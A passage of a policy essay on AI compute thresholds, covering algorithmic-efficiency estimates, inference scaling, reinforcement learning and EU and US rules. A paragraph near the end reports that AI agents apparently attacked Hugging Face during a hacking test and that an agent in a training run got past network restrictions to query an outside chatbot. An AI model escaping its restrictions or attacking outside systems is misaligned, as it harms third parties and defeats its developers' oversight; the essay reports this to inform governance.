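Bommasani wanted NeurIPS, the largest conference on machine learning, to hold debates and survey its members on such questions. He also thought wider discussion might turn up better triggers, such as properties of companies instead of models. His one-paragraph overview cites six works, including two of his own, both in the third camp. It is good evidence that specialists disagreed, but not of how many took each side.

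## Algorithmic efficiency and fixed thresholds

Hooker and the defenders of thresholds disagreed about how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. Researchers measure this by choosing a level of performance and recording how many operations developers needed to reach it at different dates. In 2020 Danny Hernandez, who had co-written OpenAI's *AI and compute*, and Tom Brown found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012, which means the requirement halved about every 15 months over seven years. A later study put the halving time at nine months, but both studies measured image recognition rather than the language models that lawmakers had in mind.

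### Estimates for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, each giving a model's loss on a standard collection of text. They started from a scaling law in which loss has two parts. One part shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the other shrinks as it trains on more data. They then let both parts shrink with time as well:

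loss = A × e^(−a × years) / parameters^α + B × e^(−b × years) / tokens^β

The letters are constants that they fitted to the data. The terms containing "years" capture how much better a later model performs with the same number of parameters and tokens. Training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, so needing fewer of either reduces it. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3, and later writers round the 2.8 to 3.

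The estimate deliberately covers only pre-training, so it leaves out everything developers do to a model afterwards. It is also based on loss, which is a poor guide to particular abilities.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures abilities more directly. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score near 100%, so the paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Its formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and the predicted score is 50% when the two are equal. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

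They then had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. They compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, since any difference between these should come from compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 each time compute grew by a factor of e, about 2.7. After subtracting the effect of compute from the scores of the best models, they found that the remainder, which they attribute to better methods, rose by 0.297 a year. The two numbers give the annual saving:

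e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, with a range of 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the effect of compute, which the researchers could estimate from only 12 models in three families. The two older Llama families imply a factor of four or five a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20. Extra compute improved the Llama 3.1 models less, so the formula attributes more of the overall progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain this and trust the Llama 3.1 figure less than the others.

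### The argument for much faster progress

On 24 December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper does not use a scaling law. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with each model's score on an index by the company Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, it lists the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them.

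The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level, and by a factor of about 60 in an average that gave more weight to the levels the author judged most informative. The author's best guess, after considering other research, was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2 and 200.

The results for single levels range from 2 times a year to 30,000. The highest is for the level of 45 points, which xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach, using a huge amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less. Algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week, so the high result partly reflects how inefficient Grok 3 was. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average falls to 44 times a year and the median stays at 16.

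Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, criticised the method in the comments. He thought the wide spread in its results showed it was unreliable. He added that developers increasingly train for popular benchmarks, that test questions leak into training data, and that newer models do more of their computation when answering. He still agreed that a factor of 3 a year was too low for this kind of progress.

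The two then made forecasts from the same starting point, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The MIRI author predicted that in September 2026 the least compute needed to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, and Shah predicted 3 × 10²³. These forecasts imply 20-fold and 13-fold reductions in a year, so the two disagreed less than they had seemed to. Checking the forecasts requires scores on the 2025 version of the index, because its mix of benchmarks changes over time.

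### Why the estimates differ

MIRI measured how quickly other developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached. In both papers, Ho and colleagues tried to measure how much better methods had become in general. Catching up is easier, because a follower knows the result is possible and can train on the stronger model's outputs. The *Rosetta Stone* paper excludes known distilled models from its main estimate, whereas MIRI includes them. When Ho and colleagues tried a method much like MIRI's in an appendix, they got a median efficiency gain of about 10× a year, with a range of 2× to 400×, and called the method "quite unreliable".

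For a compute threshold, catching up is the more relevant measure. A regulator who wants to know which models have a certain ability needs to know the smallest training run that can produce it, by any method. European law also excludes the parent model's compute from a distilled model's total, so the legal count reflects all the compute a follower saves through distillation. But distillation requires an existing stronger model, which the threshold may well have covered.

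Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. It also warns that most of the gains may come from better training data, which would make "algorithmic progress" the wrong name for them. The source of the gains matters little for a threshold, because the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls either way.

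### What happens to a capability that took 10²⁵ operations

Suppose that in 2023 a developer needed 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, to give a model some ability. The compute needed three years later is 10²⁵ divided by the annual saving three times over:

| Saving per year | Basis | Operations needed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Heim's assumption in 2023 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
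| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 8.6 times | MIRI, for GPT-4's level | 1.6 × 10²² |
| 20 times | MIRI, best guess | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then after three years a capability that required 10²⁵ operations needs only slightly more compute than GPT-3 did. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, it needs about a seventh of GPT-3's compute. The last row is not believable as a three-year forecast, because it implies that a single A100 chip at top speed would finish the run in under two days. MIRI meant its best guess of 20 times a year to cover the couple of years up to December 2025 and the year after.

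The row for GPT-4's level uses the most relevant data. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index, and the compute needed to reach 20 points fell by a factor of 8.6 per year between March 2023 and July 2025, or about 150 over the 28 months. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a model with a similar score would have needed about 1.3 × 10²³ by July 2025.

A run of that size costs between $90,000 and $700,000 at the prices assumed by Heim and Koessler and by Sastry and colleagues. In 2023 Heim expected the cost of a model like GPT-4 to fall to $100,000 in 2030 or later. This nearly happened about five years early, judging by benchmark scores. The comparison favours the newer models, because the index emphasises skills that developers began training for only after GPT-4, and some of its scores for older models are estimates.

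Even the slowest plausible rate of algorithmic progress undermines a fixed threshold within a few years. If the compute needed falls by a factor of only 1.8 a year, the bottom of the 2024 interval, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take 1.7 × 10²⁴ in 2026.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling compute requirements help the leading companies too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats better algorithms and cheaper chips together, because both give developers more performance per dollar. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

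Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of improving efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer reaches a higher level with the same money. In their example, a large company, a medium-sized firm and an individual each spend a constant amount on training. As efficiency improves, the large company is the first to train a model with some new ability. The medium-sized firm does so later, and the individual later still, by which time the large company's models are well ahead.

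Because of the access effect, models with the ability that worried lawmakers eventually appear below a fixed threshold. The delay depends on how far above the threshold the ability first appeared:

years until the ability falls below the threshold = log(first run / threshold) / log(saving per year)

If a new ability first appears in a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, developers can reproduce the ability with fewer than 10²⁵ operations after 2.1 years. The delay falls to 1.3 years at a factor of 6 and to about nine months at a factor of 20.

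Because of the performance effect, models just below a fixed threshold get better every year. *Rosetta Stone* estimates that better methods add about 0.3 a year to a model's capability score at the same training compute. Three years after GPT-4, a run of the same size would therefore reach about 2.5, the score of OpenAI's later model o3. The estimated gain ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, so the score could be anywhere from 1.9, below the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 3.1, well above GPT-5.

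Despite both effects, the threshold still helps a government examine abilities when they first appear, because the largest runs remain above it. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the time before an ability spreads to prepare for it, by requiring leading developers to test their models thoroughly and share what they find. The threshold is much less useful for keeping track of everyone with a certain ability, because the government loses sight of them after a year or two.

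### Who reaches dangerous abilities first

This defence of thresholds depends on the claim by Pilz and colleagues that the largest investors generally encounter new abilities first, including dangerous ones. Scores from 2025 support part of this claim. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, the models that set new records after October 2024 include o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from companies that spend heavily on compute.

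However, the lead over other developers was short. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 of one another, or some four months of progress at the frontier's pace. Grok 4, which xAI built with a great deal of compute, came out on 9 July 2025 and scored at least 65 on the index that MIRI used. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp passed that score 82 days later, with training compute well below the European threshold. Any warning regulators got from Grok 4 gave them less than three months before a model outside the compute presumption did as well on the same tests.

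The leaders' ranking also followed training compute less closely than the claim requires. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 on the *Rosetta Stone* scale, below OpenAI's smaller o1-mini at 2.16, which used more compute while answering. The company that got there first was still one of the largest investors, so the claim still holds for companies. It is weaker for individual models, which are what training thresholds apply to.

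These scores don't measure danger. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model's average is weak evidence of whether it can help someone make a pathogen. Pilz and colleagues make an exception for specialised models and accept that a company may not notice a dangerous ability until after it releases the model. When a model is the first to have an ability, society gains time to prepare only if somebody tests for it.

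Their simple model's assumptions fail in ways that can make the lead longer or shorter than it predicts. Leaders increase their spending faster than others do and keep their best methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which presents work by University of Chicago researchers, found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test, which favours companies that have it. These factors lengthen the lead. But if a company publishes its model's parameters, or a thief leaks them, everyone gains the ability at once without having to train anything.

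### Gains made after training

Developers can also improve a model a great deal without another large training run. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a model a web browser, showing it solved examples, or having it produce many answers and pick the best. They defined the compute-equivalent gain of a technique as the factor by which training compute would have to increase to give the same improvement. If a model with a calculator does as well as one trained with five times the compute and no calculator, the gain is 5.

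| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a search engine, calculator and other tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Rating 100 answers and submitting the best | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

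Toolformer has 6.7 billion parameters, yet it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on math word problems. "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed techniques like this, which improve a model after its initial training. Most of them improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

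The figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often could give only a lower limit. Each gain also applies only to the tasks on which researchers measured it, while more training compute tends to help across tasks. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on human instructions, the technique with the largest gain, improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would have, but it gave no gain on many other language tasks.

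These gains are hard to account for in a compute threshold. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and adds a technique with a gain of 5, the model performs, on some tasks, like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, but the compute total that counts under the law barely changes. The EU counts compute used for fine-tuning, but step-by-step prompting uses no training compute, and a customer can do it long after the developer has finished counting.

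Davidson and colleagues recommended a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. The equivalent for compute is the lower threshold that Heim and Koessler suggested. To cover any model that could match a 10²⁵ run after a 5- to 20-fold gain, a government would need a threshold between 5 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴. That threshold would also cover many models that nobody has improved and that pose no unusual risk.

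### Rising budgets

A fixed threshold misses some models, but it also covers more and more that are no longer exceptional. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a run that matched the frontier in 2023 will be one sixty-fourth the size of the largest run in 2026. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that the number of new models above a fixed threshold would rise each year, with a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

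Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1 times a year, and allocated 30–40% of it to training models that companies release. They then divided this share among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models ten times larger received roughly ten times as much of the total compute, and they assumed this would continue.

Their method gave ranges that included every actual count when tested on the years 2020 to 2023. They had fitted the method to data from those same years, so the test supports it less than it appears to. The data also leave out less prominent models, so the true number above a threshold may be higher.

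Covering the extra models takes up regulators' time and imposes duties on companies whose models are well behind the best. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either make duties lighter for less risky models while hiring more staff, or exclude some models from the rules. The access effect complicates this choice because the abilities that justified the threshold in 2023 are now common among models both above and below it. The threshold should rise if those abilities turned out to be harmless and fall if they are dangerous.

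### Thresholds that change over time

A threshold can move in either direction, and the results differ enormously after only three years:

| Design | A threshold of 10²⁵ in 2023 becomes, in 2026 | Purpose it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10²⁵ | A stable rule that companies can plan around | Covers ordinary models and misses efficient ones |
| Rises with the largest runs, 4 times a year | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | Examining abilities nobody has seen before | Drops models whose abilities may still be dangerous |
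| Falls with efficiency, 3 to 6 times a year | 3.7 × 10²³ to 4.6 × 10²² | Keeping track of one known ability | Covers many weak models and small developers |
| Relative, such as a tenth of the largest run | Depends on the largest run | Examining a steady number of leading models | Requires knowing the largest run |

Only the falling threshold follows a dangerous ability as it spreads, but it does so very crudely. If it fell by a factor of 6 each year, it would have dropped below GPT-3's training compute by 2026, although GPT-3 is much weaker than the models that prompted the rule. Older methods use more operations to produce less capable models, and a count of operations doesn't adjust for the method. Effective compute, the adjusted count that Heim and Koessler thought promising, would fix this, but calculating it requires the same estimates of efficiency gains that range from 1 to 50 times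 a year.

Under a treaty that forbids training above a compute ceiling, however, the ceiling would naturally fall over time. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an agreement to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model. He points out that governments must lower the ceiling once developers can train such a model below it. As the compute needed keeps falling, governments must also monitor ever smaller clusters, and the approach would probably fail if a single consumer chip became sufficient.

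Barnett cites compute savings of 3 to 60 times a year. The states would have to cut the ceiling tenfold about every two years at the low rate, and about every seven months at the high rate. He therefore wants them to restrict research that makes general AI more efficient, for instance by tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work, though he expects this would be hard to enforce and verify. His proposal goes far beyond what a reporting threshold requires.

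A threshold can rise on a schedule or through regular reviews. A schedule is predictable, but it commits lawmakers to a forecast. A schedule based on the tenfold annual growth that OpenAI reported in 2018 would have raised a threshold of 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ in three years, about 16 times higher than fourfold growth would have. Reviews avoid this problem if officials carry them out on time. The European Commission can already change its threshold this way.

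A relative threshold adjusts without a forecast. In one version that Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator would note the largest training run so far and, for the next three months, cover every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They expect this to cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, or 6 to 8 if the cutoff were about a third of the largest run.

This steadiness comes partly from their method, which assumes that companies will keep dividing compute between large and small models in the same proportions, so the number of models near the top hardly depends on total compute. The actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7, 19, 16 and 11 in the years from 2020 to 2023. Regulators should expect similar swings, which are still easier to plan for than constant growth.

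Under a relative threshold, developers would need to know how large their competitors' training runs were to work out their own duties, and companies now rarely publish such figures. The regulator could collect the figures in confidence and announce only the resulting threshold, but outsiders could not check it. One company could also exempt its rivals by training a model ten times larger than anyone else's, although the rivals' models would be no safer than before.

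Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a rising threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute behind a model or from its position relative to the frontier. The work of Pilz and colleagues suggests that the answer may differ by ability. Where the best models help defenders, as they may in finding software flaws before criminals do, an ability becomes less dangerous as those models improve, and a threshold that rises with them makes sense. Where attackers have the advantage, a better model may not undo the damage. Even a very good protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. For such abilities, a rising threshold would stop covering models just as more people became able to train them.

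Rising and relative thresholds also depend on the leading companies continuing to increase their training compute. If these companies improve their models mainly by other means, the largest training run stops growing, the threshold stops rising, and efficient models fall below it, as they do with a fixed threshold.

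## Inference and reinforcement learning since late 2024

On 12 September 2024, while Newsom was still deciding whether to sign California's bill, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that gives better answers when it computes for longer before replying. The thresholds in force and under debate counted only the compute used to make a model, but much of o1's ability depended on the compute it used each time it answered a question.

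### What changed with o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's results to reinforcement learning and to the time the model spends on each problem. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, described this kind of training to 80,000 Hours. Developers give the model problems with answers that a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. If the answer is right, the developers adjust the parameters to make the model more likely to reason that way again. Some also reward good intermediate steps. Without such training, Ord said, a model that tries to reason for ten times longer becomes incoherent.

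Reinforcement learning therefore makes extra inference useful, and a developer can add more of either. OpenAI reported that o1 improved steadily with both. It also tried a simpler way of spending more compute, which was to generate 64 answers to each question and take the most common one:

| Test | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o, vote among 64 | o1, one answer | o1, vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
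| AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students | 9.3% | 13.4% | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions | 50.6% | 56.1% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

On the mathematics exam, o1's score rose from 74% to 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 answers per problem and used a trained scoring function to choose among them. This took about a thousand times the compute. On the science questions, 64 times the compute added less than one percentage point.

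The largest gain came in programming. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows contestants 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points under that limit and 362, above the gold medal threshold, with 10,000 submissions per problem. The result of testing the model for a dangerous skill would also depend heavily on how much compute the testers were willing to use.

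### How much inference replaces how much training

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examined several techniques for making this tradeoff a year before o1, including step-by-step reasoning and pruning, which removes parameters that a model can do without. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes its rule of thumb that each technique can save about a factor of ten in compute. Saving on training this way requires 10 to 100 times more inference compute.

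Developers can also use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, far more than the amount that minimises training compute for a given level of performance, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run than an equally capable larger one. A company that expects many users may therefore cross a legal compute threshold with a model no better than one that a rival trained with less compute.

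MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens of inference to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while a model trained with 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, although MIRI puts the gap at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. The difference in compute is probably smaller, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute usually has about a third of the parameters and so uses about a third as much compute per token. At that rate, 14 times the tokens would take less than five times the compute.

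Ord's estimate is that ten times more inference improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. In early 2025 he offered a formula for the middle of that range, measured in powers of ten:

effective scale-up = scale-up of pre-training + 0.7 × scale-up of inference

The formula shows how much extra inference would lift a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, to the level of a larger one:

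| Value of ten times more inference | Extra inference to match a 10²⁵ model | Extra inference to match a 10²⁶ model |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times more pre-training | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 5 times more pre-training (Ord's formula) | 27 times | 720 times |
| 10 times more pre-training | 10 times | 100 times |

These figures hold only as long as extra inference keeps helping, and both MIRI and Ord warn that gains usually level off, at a point that depends on the model. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored up to 88%, compared with about 8% for o1-mini, while using 10,000 times as much compute. Some of that gain came from better training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of inference. Running o3 was also expensive. Ord said it wrote as much text as the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle his ten-year-old could do in a couple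 of minutes.

### Ord on inference at deployment

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025) starts from reports that leading companies had gained little from pre-training models much larger than GPT-4, perhaps because they were running out of good text. GPT-4.5, which reportedly used ten times GPT-4's compute, came out soon afterwards. Ord told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI had announced it quietly, had said it was not a frontier model, and had soon planned to retire it. He acknowledged that not everyone agreed that pre-training had stalled.

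He argued that if companies mainly add inference at deployment, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference. Regulators could not easily fix the threshold by counting inference as well. A training threshold identifies the trained model itself as dangerous, whereas a combined threshold would also depend on how the model is used, so the same model could exceed it for one customer but not for another.

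The extra compute may also go unnoticed. For a model like GPT-4, Ord assumes about a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Using a million times more inference on a single question would generate a billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of the number used in training. Generating a token takes about a third of the operations needed to train on one, so the answer would use around one thirty-thousandth of the training compute. At 40% of peak speed, 100 H100 chips would finish it in about 14 hours. A cloud provider watching for another GPT-4-sized training run would not notice this.

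Extra inference also changes who can afford the best performance. A company pays for pre-training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays for extra inference on every answer. OpenAI had already introduced a subscription at ten times the usual price for the versions of its models that compute the longest. Ord worried most about companies and governments privately spending a million times the normal compute on work that mattered to them, gaining abilities the public had not seen.

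The same costs could slow the impact of very capable systems. If a model needs 100 times more inference, the chips that trained it can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Ord gives the example of a human-level system that might have cost $1 an hour to run but instead costs $10,000. Few businesses would use it at that price, but a government could pay to demonstrate it to legislators or to study its behaviour before it became cheap.

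Stolen or published parameters would also be less useful, because whoever has them still needs the chips to run them. The exception is someone who wants only a few very good answers, for example about making a biological weapon. That person can run heavy inference on a handful of questions, so more of the models already available would be good enough.

### Inference inside training

The consequences differ when a developer uses the extra inference to produce training data. In the simplest version, a reasoning model writes many mathematical proofs and programs, and the developer checks them automatically and pre-trains the next model on the best ones. This could revive pre-training if a shortage of good text was holding it back.

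Ord was more concerned about iterated distillation and amplification, a training cycle that DeepMind used for its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program's network could evaluate a position without looking ahead. DeepMind strengthened it with a search that looked many moves ahead and ran the network thousands of times, had the strengthened version play 25,000 games against itself, and trained the network to reach the same conclusions without searching. The improved network made the search better, and the cycle repeated. After more than 1,000 rounds, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, it still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

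A company that did this with language models would pay for the inference once, and the finished model would be cheap for everyone to run. Its parameters would again be worth stealing, and publishing them would again spread the ability widely. Ord thought this exact procedure had perhaps a 10% chance of working for language models, and that something similar had better odds. Success is easy to verify in mathematics and programming, as it is in Go, but harder in many other tasks.

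Outsiders might also know less about the most advanced models. Ord writes that the EU AI Act requires oversight only once a company places a model on the European market, so the company could keep improving it internally without anyone noticing. This is too strong, because a company may have to notify the European Commission before a large training run begins. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) also cites legal research concluding that the Act covers AI systems used only inside a company, with narrow exceptions. It is still unclear how the Act's duties work for these systems.

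### How Ord revised his claim about thresholds

GovAI published a new version of the essay in October 2025. The main scenarios are the same, but Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, is much more cautious about thresholds:

| | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on governance by threshold | Would "derail" it | Could "potentially undermine" it |
| Heading of the passage on thresholds | "Breaking the strategy" | "Complicate the strategy" |
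| Verdict | A big challenge for thresholds | Not necessarily a reason to abandon them |
| Value of securing a model's parameters | Falls | Falls "somewhat" |

In between, he had told 80,000 Hours that he did not think anyone could overcome the problem. The October text gives his reasons for keeping thresholds anyway. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be among those with the largest training runs, and inference has limits of its own. These reasons are enough if a threshold only has to pick out the leading models for examination, as Heim and Koessler wanted, but not if regulators want to find every model with a particular dangerous ability.

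Ord also says more about remedies in the October version. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act requires developers to take inference into account when they assess a model. Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on capability tests if testers assume a generous inference budget. He also keeps the February idea of a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models whose post-training lets them use a lot of inference, but warns that it would blur the rules. The lower threshold would also cover far more models, since most developers now train their leading models to reason. The October version omits the 0.7 formula.

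### Whether reinforcement learning counts as training

The law is clearer about inference during training than about inference at deployment. The EU's threshold applies to the cumulative compute used for training. Recital 111 counts activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Reinforcement learning is not named but fits the description, and Ord reads the Act the same way. This leaves some room for dispute, because a recital creates no duties itself.

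Since the Commission counts even discarded samples of synthetic data, failed attempts during reinforcement learning should count too, and these can use a lot of compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes another six, so each token takes roughly eight if the developer learns from every attempt.

Pre-training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the European threshold of 10²⁵. To cross it, the developer would have to generate and learn from about 20 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning, or two billion attempts of 10,000 tokens each. A small developer could therefore use a good deal of reinforcement learning and stay below the threshold.

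The largest companies have used much more compute for post-training. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10²⁶ operations on post-training for Grok 4, enough to cross both the European threshold and the revoked American one without any pre-training. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler left fine-tuning out of their proposed count partly because it usually added around 1%. That reason no longer holds for the biggest models, and a regulator who counted only pre-training would miss about half of Grok 4's total. Ord adds that the extra compute did not seem to improve Grok 4's performance much, perhaps because reinforcement learning is very inefficient at that scale.

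Even the broader European count excludes the compute used to train a distilled model's parent. If a company repeats the cycle that Ord describes with a new model each time, the official total could stay flat while the models improve, though it grows if the company keeps training the same model.

### GPT-5 and the training runs of 2026

GPT-5 showed that a company's best model need not be the one with the largest training run. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025), concluded that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released that February. Reinforcement learning was giving OpenAI more improvement for its money than further pre-training, so it could build a better model with less pre-training. GPT-5 scored well above GPT-4.5 on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues devised.

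Whether a compute threshold still covers newer models depends on where it is set. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and GPT-4.5 took ten times as many, GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10²⁶. GPT-5 could have used a tenth of that and still exceeded the European threshold of 10²⁵. Under a threshold of 10²⁶, however, a successor trained with less than half of GPT-4.5's compute would not have been covered, even though the weaker GPT-4.5 was.

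Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, because OpenAI was acquiring more chips and reinforcement learning runs would become very large. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Outsiders need to estimate Astra's training compute to check the forecast. Even Epoch AI's most reliable estimates are accurate only to within a factor of three, so outsiders could confirm a large increase but not a small one.

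OpenAI disclosed some information about its reinforcement learning in 2026. In July its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI stopped the run. The company paused training of its most capable models and, according to the Associated Press, said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

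These are a company's own accounts of its safeguards, and outsiders have little means of checking them. But they show that a model can cause trouble during training, because reinforcement learning may involve letting the model use tools and act. Rules that apply only from a model's release come too late for this. A compute threshold can apply earlier, but a regulator can't use it to identify which training runs give the model access to tools.

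### Caputo's pretraining frontier

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), by Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at Oxford's AI governance initiative, considers what would happen to the AI industry if pre-training stalled. Caputo defines the "pretraining frontier" as the highest level of general ability that developers can reach by pre-training larger models. One estimate puts the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, of which leading models had used around 15 trillion. Companies already seemed to be having difficulty.

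Caputo expected other companies to catch up with the leaders if the frontier stopped advancing. The largest developers would need fewer chips for pre-training, so chips would become cheaper and newcomers could afford to train models of the same quality. Researchers might also leave the big companies to start their own. Regulators had been able to concentrate on a few firms because only a few could pay for the largest training runs. With many firms at the frontier, each trying a different way to advance it, regulators would have more companies to watch and would find it harder to predict where the next dangerous ability would appear.

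Caputo also thought the EU's threshold would miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities unless the Act's words about cumulative training compute were "stretched quite far" by lawyers. He was right about inference at deployment, but his claim that the Act seemed to count only pre-training is hard to reconcile with Recital 111. His objection that the Act regulates "models" when the danger may come from larger systems built around them is harder to answer, and Hooker had raised a similar problem in 2024.

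Caputo proposes counting all the compute used to develop and run a model. A cloud provider would tell regulators when a customer used more compute for inference with a model than its developer had used to train it, unless the customer was trusted or had permission. He concedes that this would be more intrusive than monitoring training runs and might not work. One problem is that the rule would flag well-known chatbots but miss a single question answered with a million times the usual inference. By Ord's arithmetic, deployment overtakes pre-training after roughly 10 billion ordinary answers, which popular commercial services usually exceed, while the single question would stay tens of thousands of times below the limit.

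Caputo recognised that the leaders might find something new to scale up and so keep their advantage. The evidence since then favours this possibility. According to figures published in November 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, so there was no sign of the slump in demand for chips that his first scenario requires.

### Chip controls when inference matters more

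Supporters of compute governance can reply that inference needs chips too. A country short of chips might still rent or smuggle enough for one training run and then use the model for years. But if good performance requires 100 times more inference, the shortage continues to limit how much the country can use the model, because each chip can handle only a hundredth as many queries. By this reasoning, chip restrictions become more important as training thresholds become less so. Caputo adds that chips designed for inference could become a new bottleneck for regulators to use.

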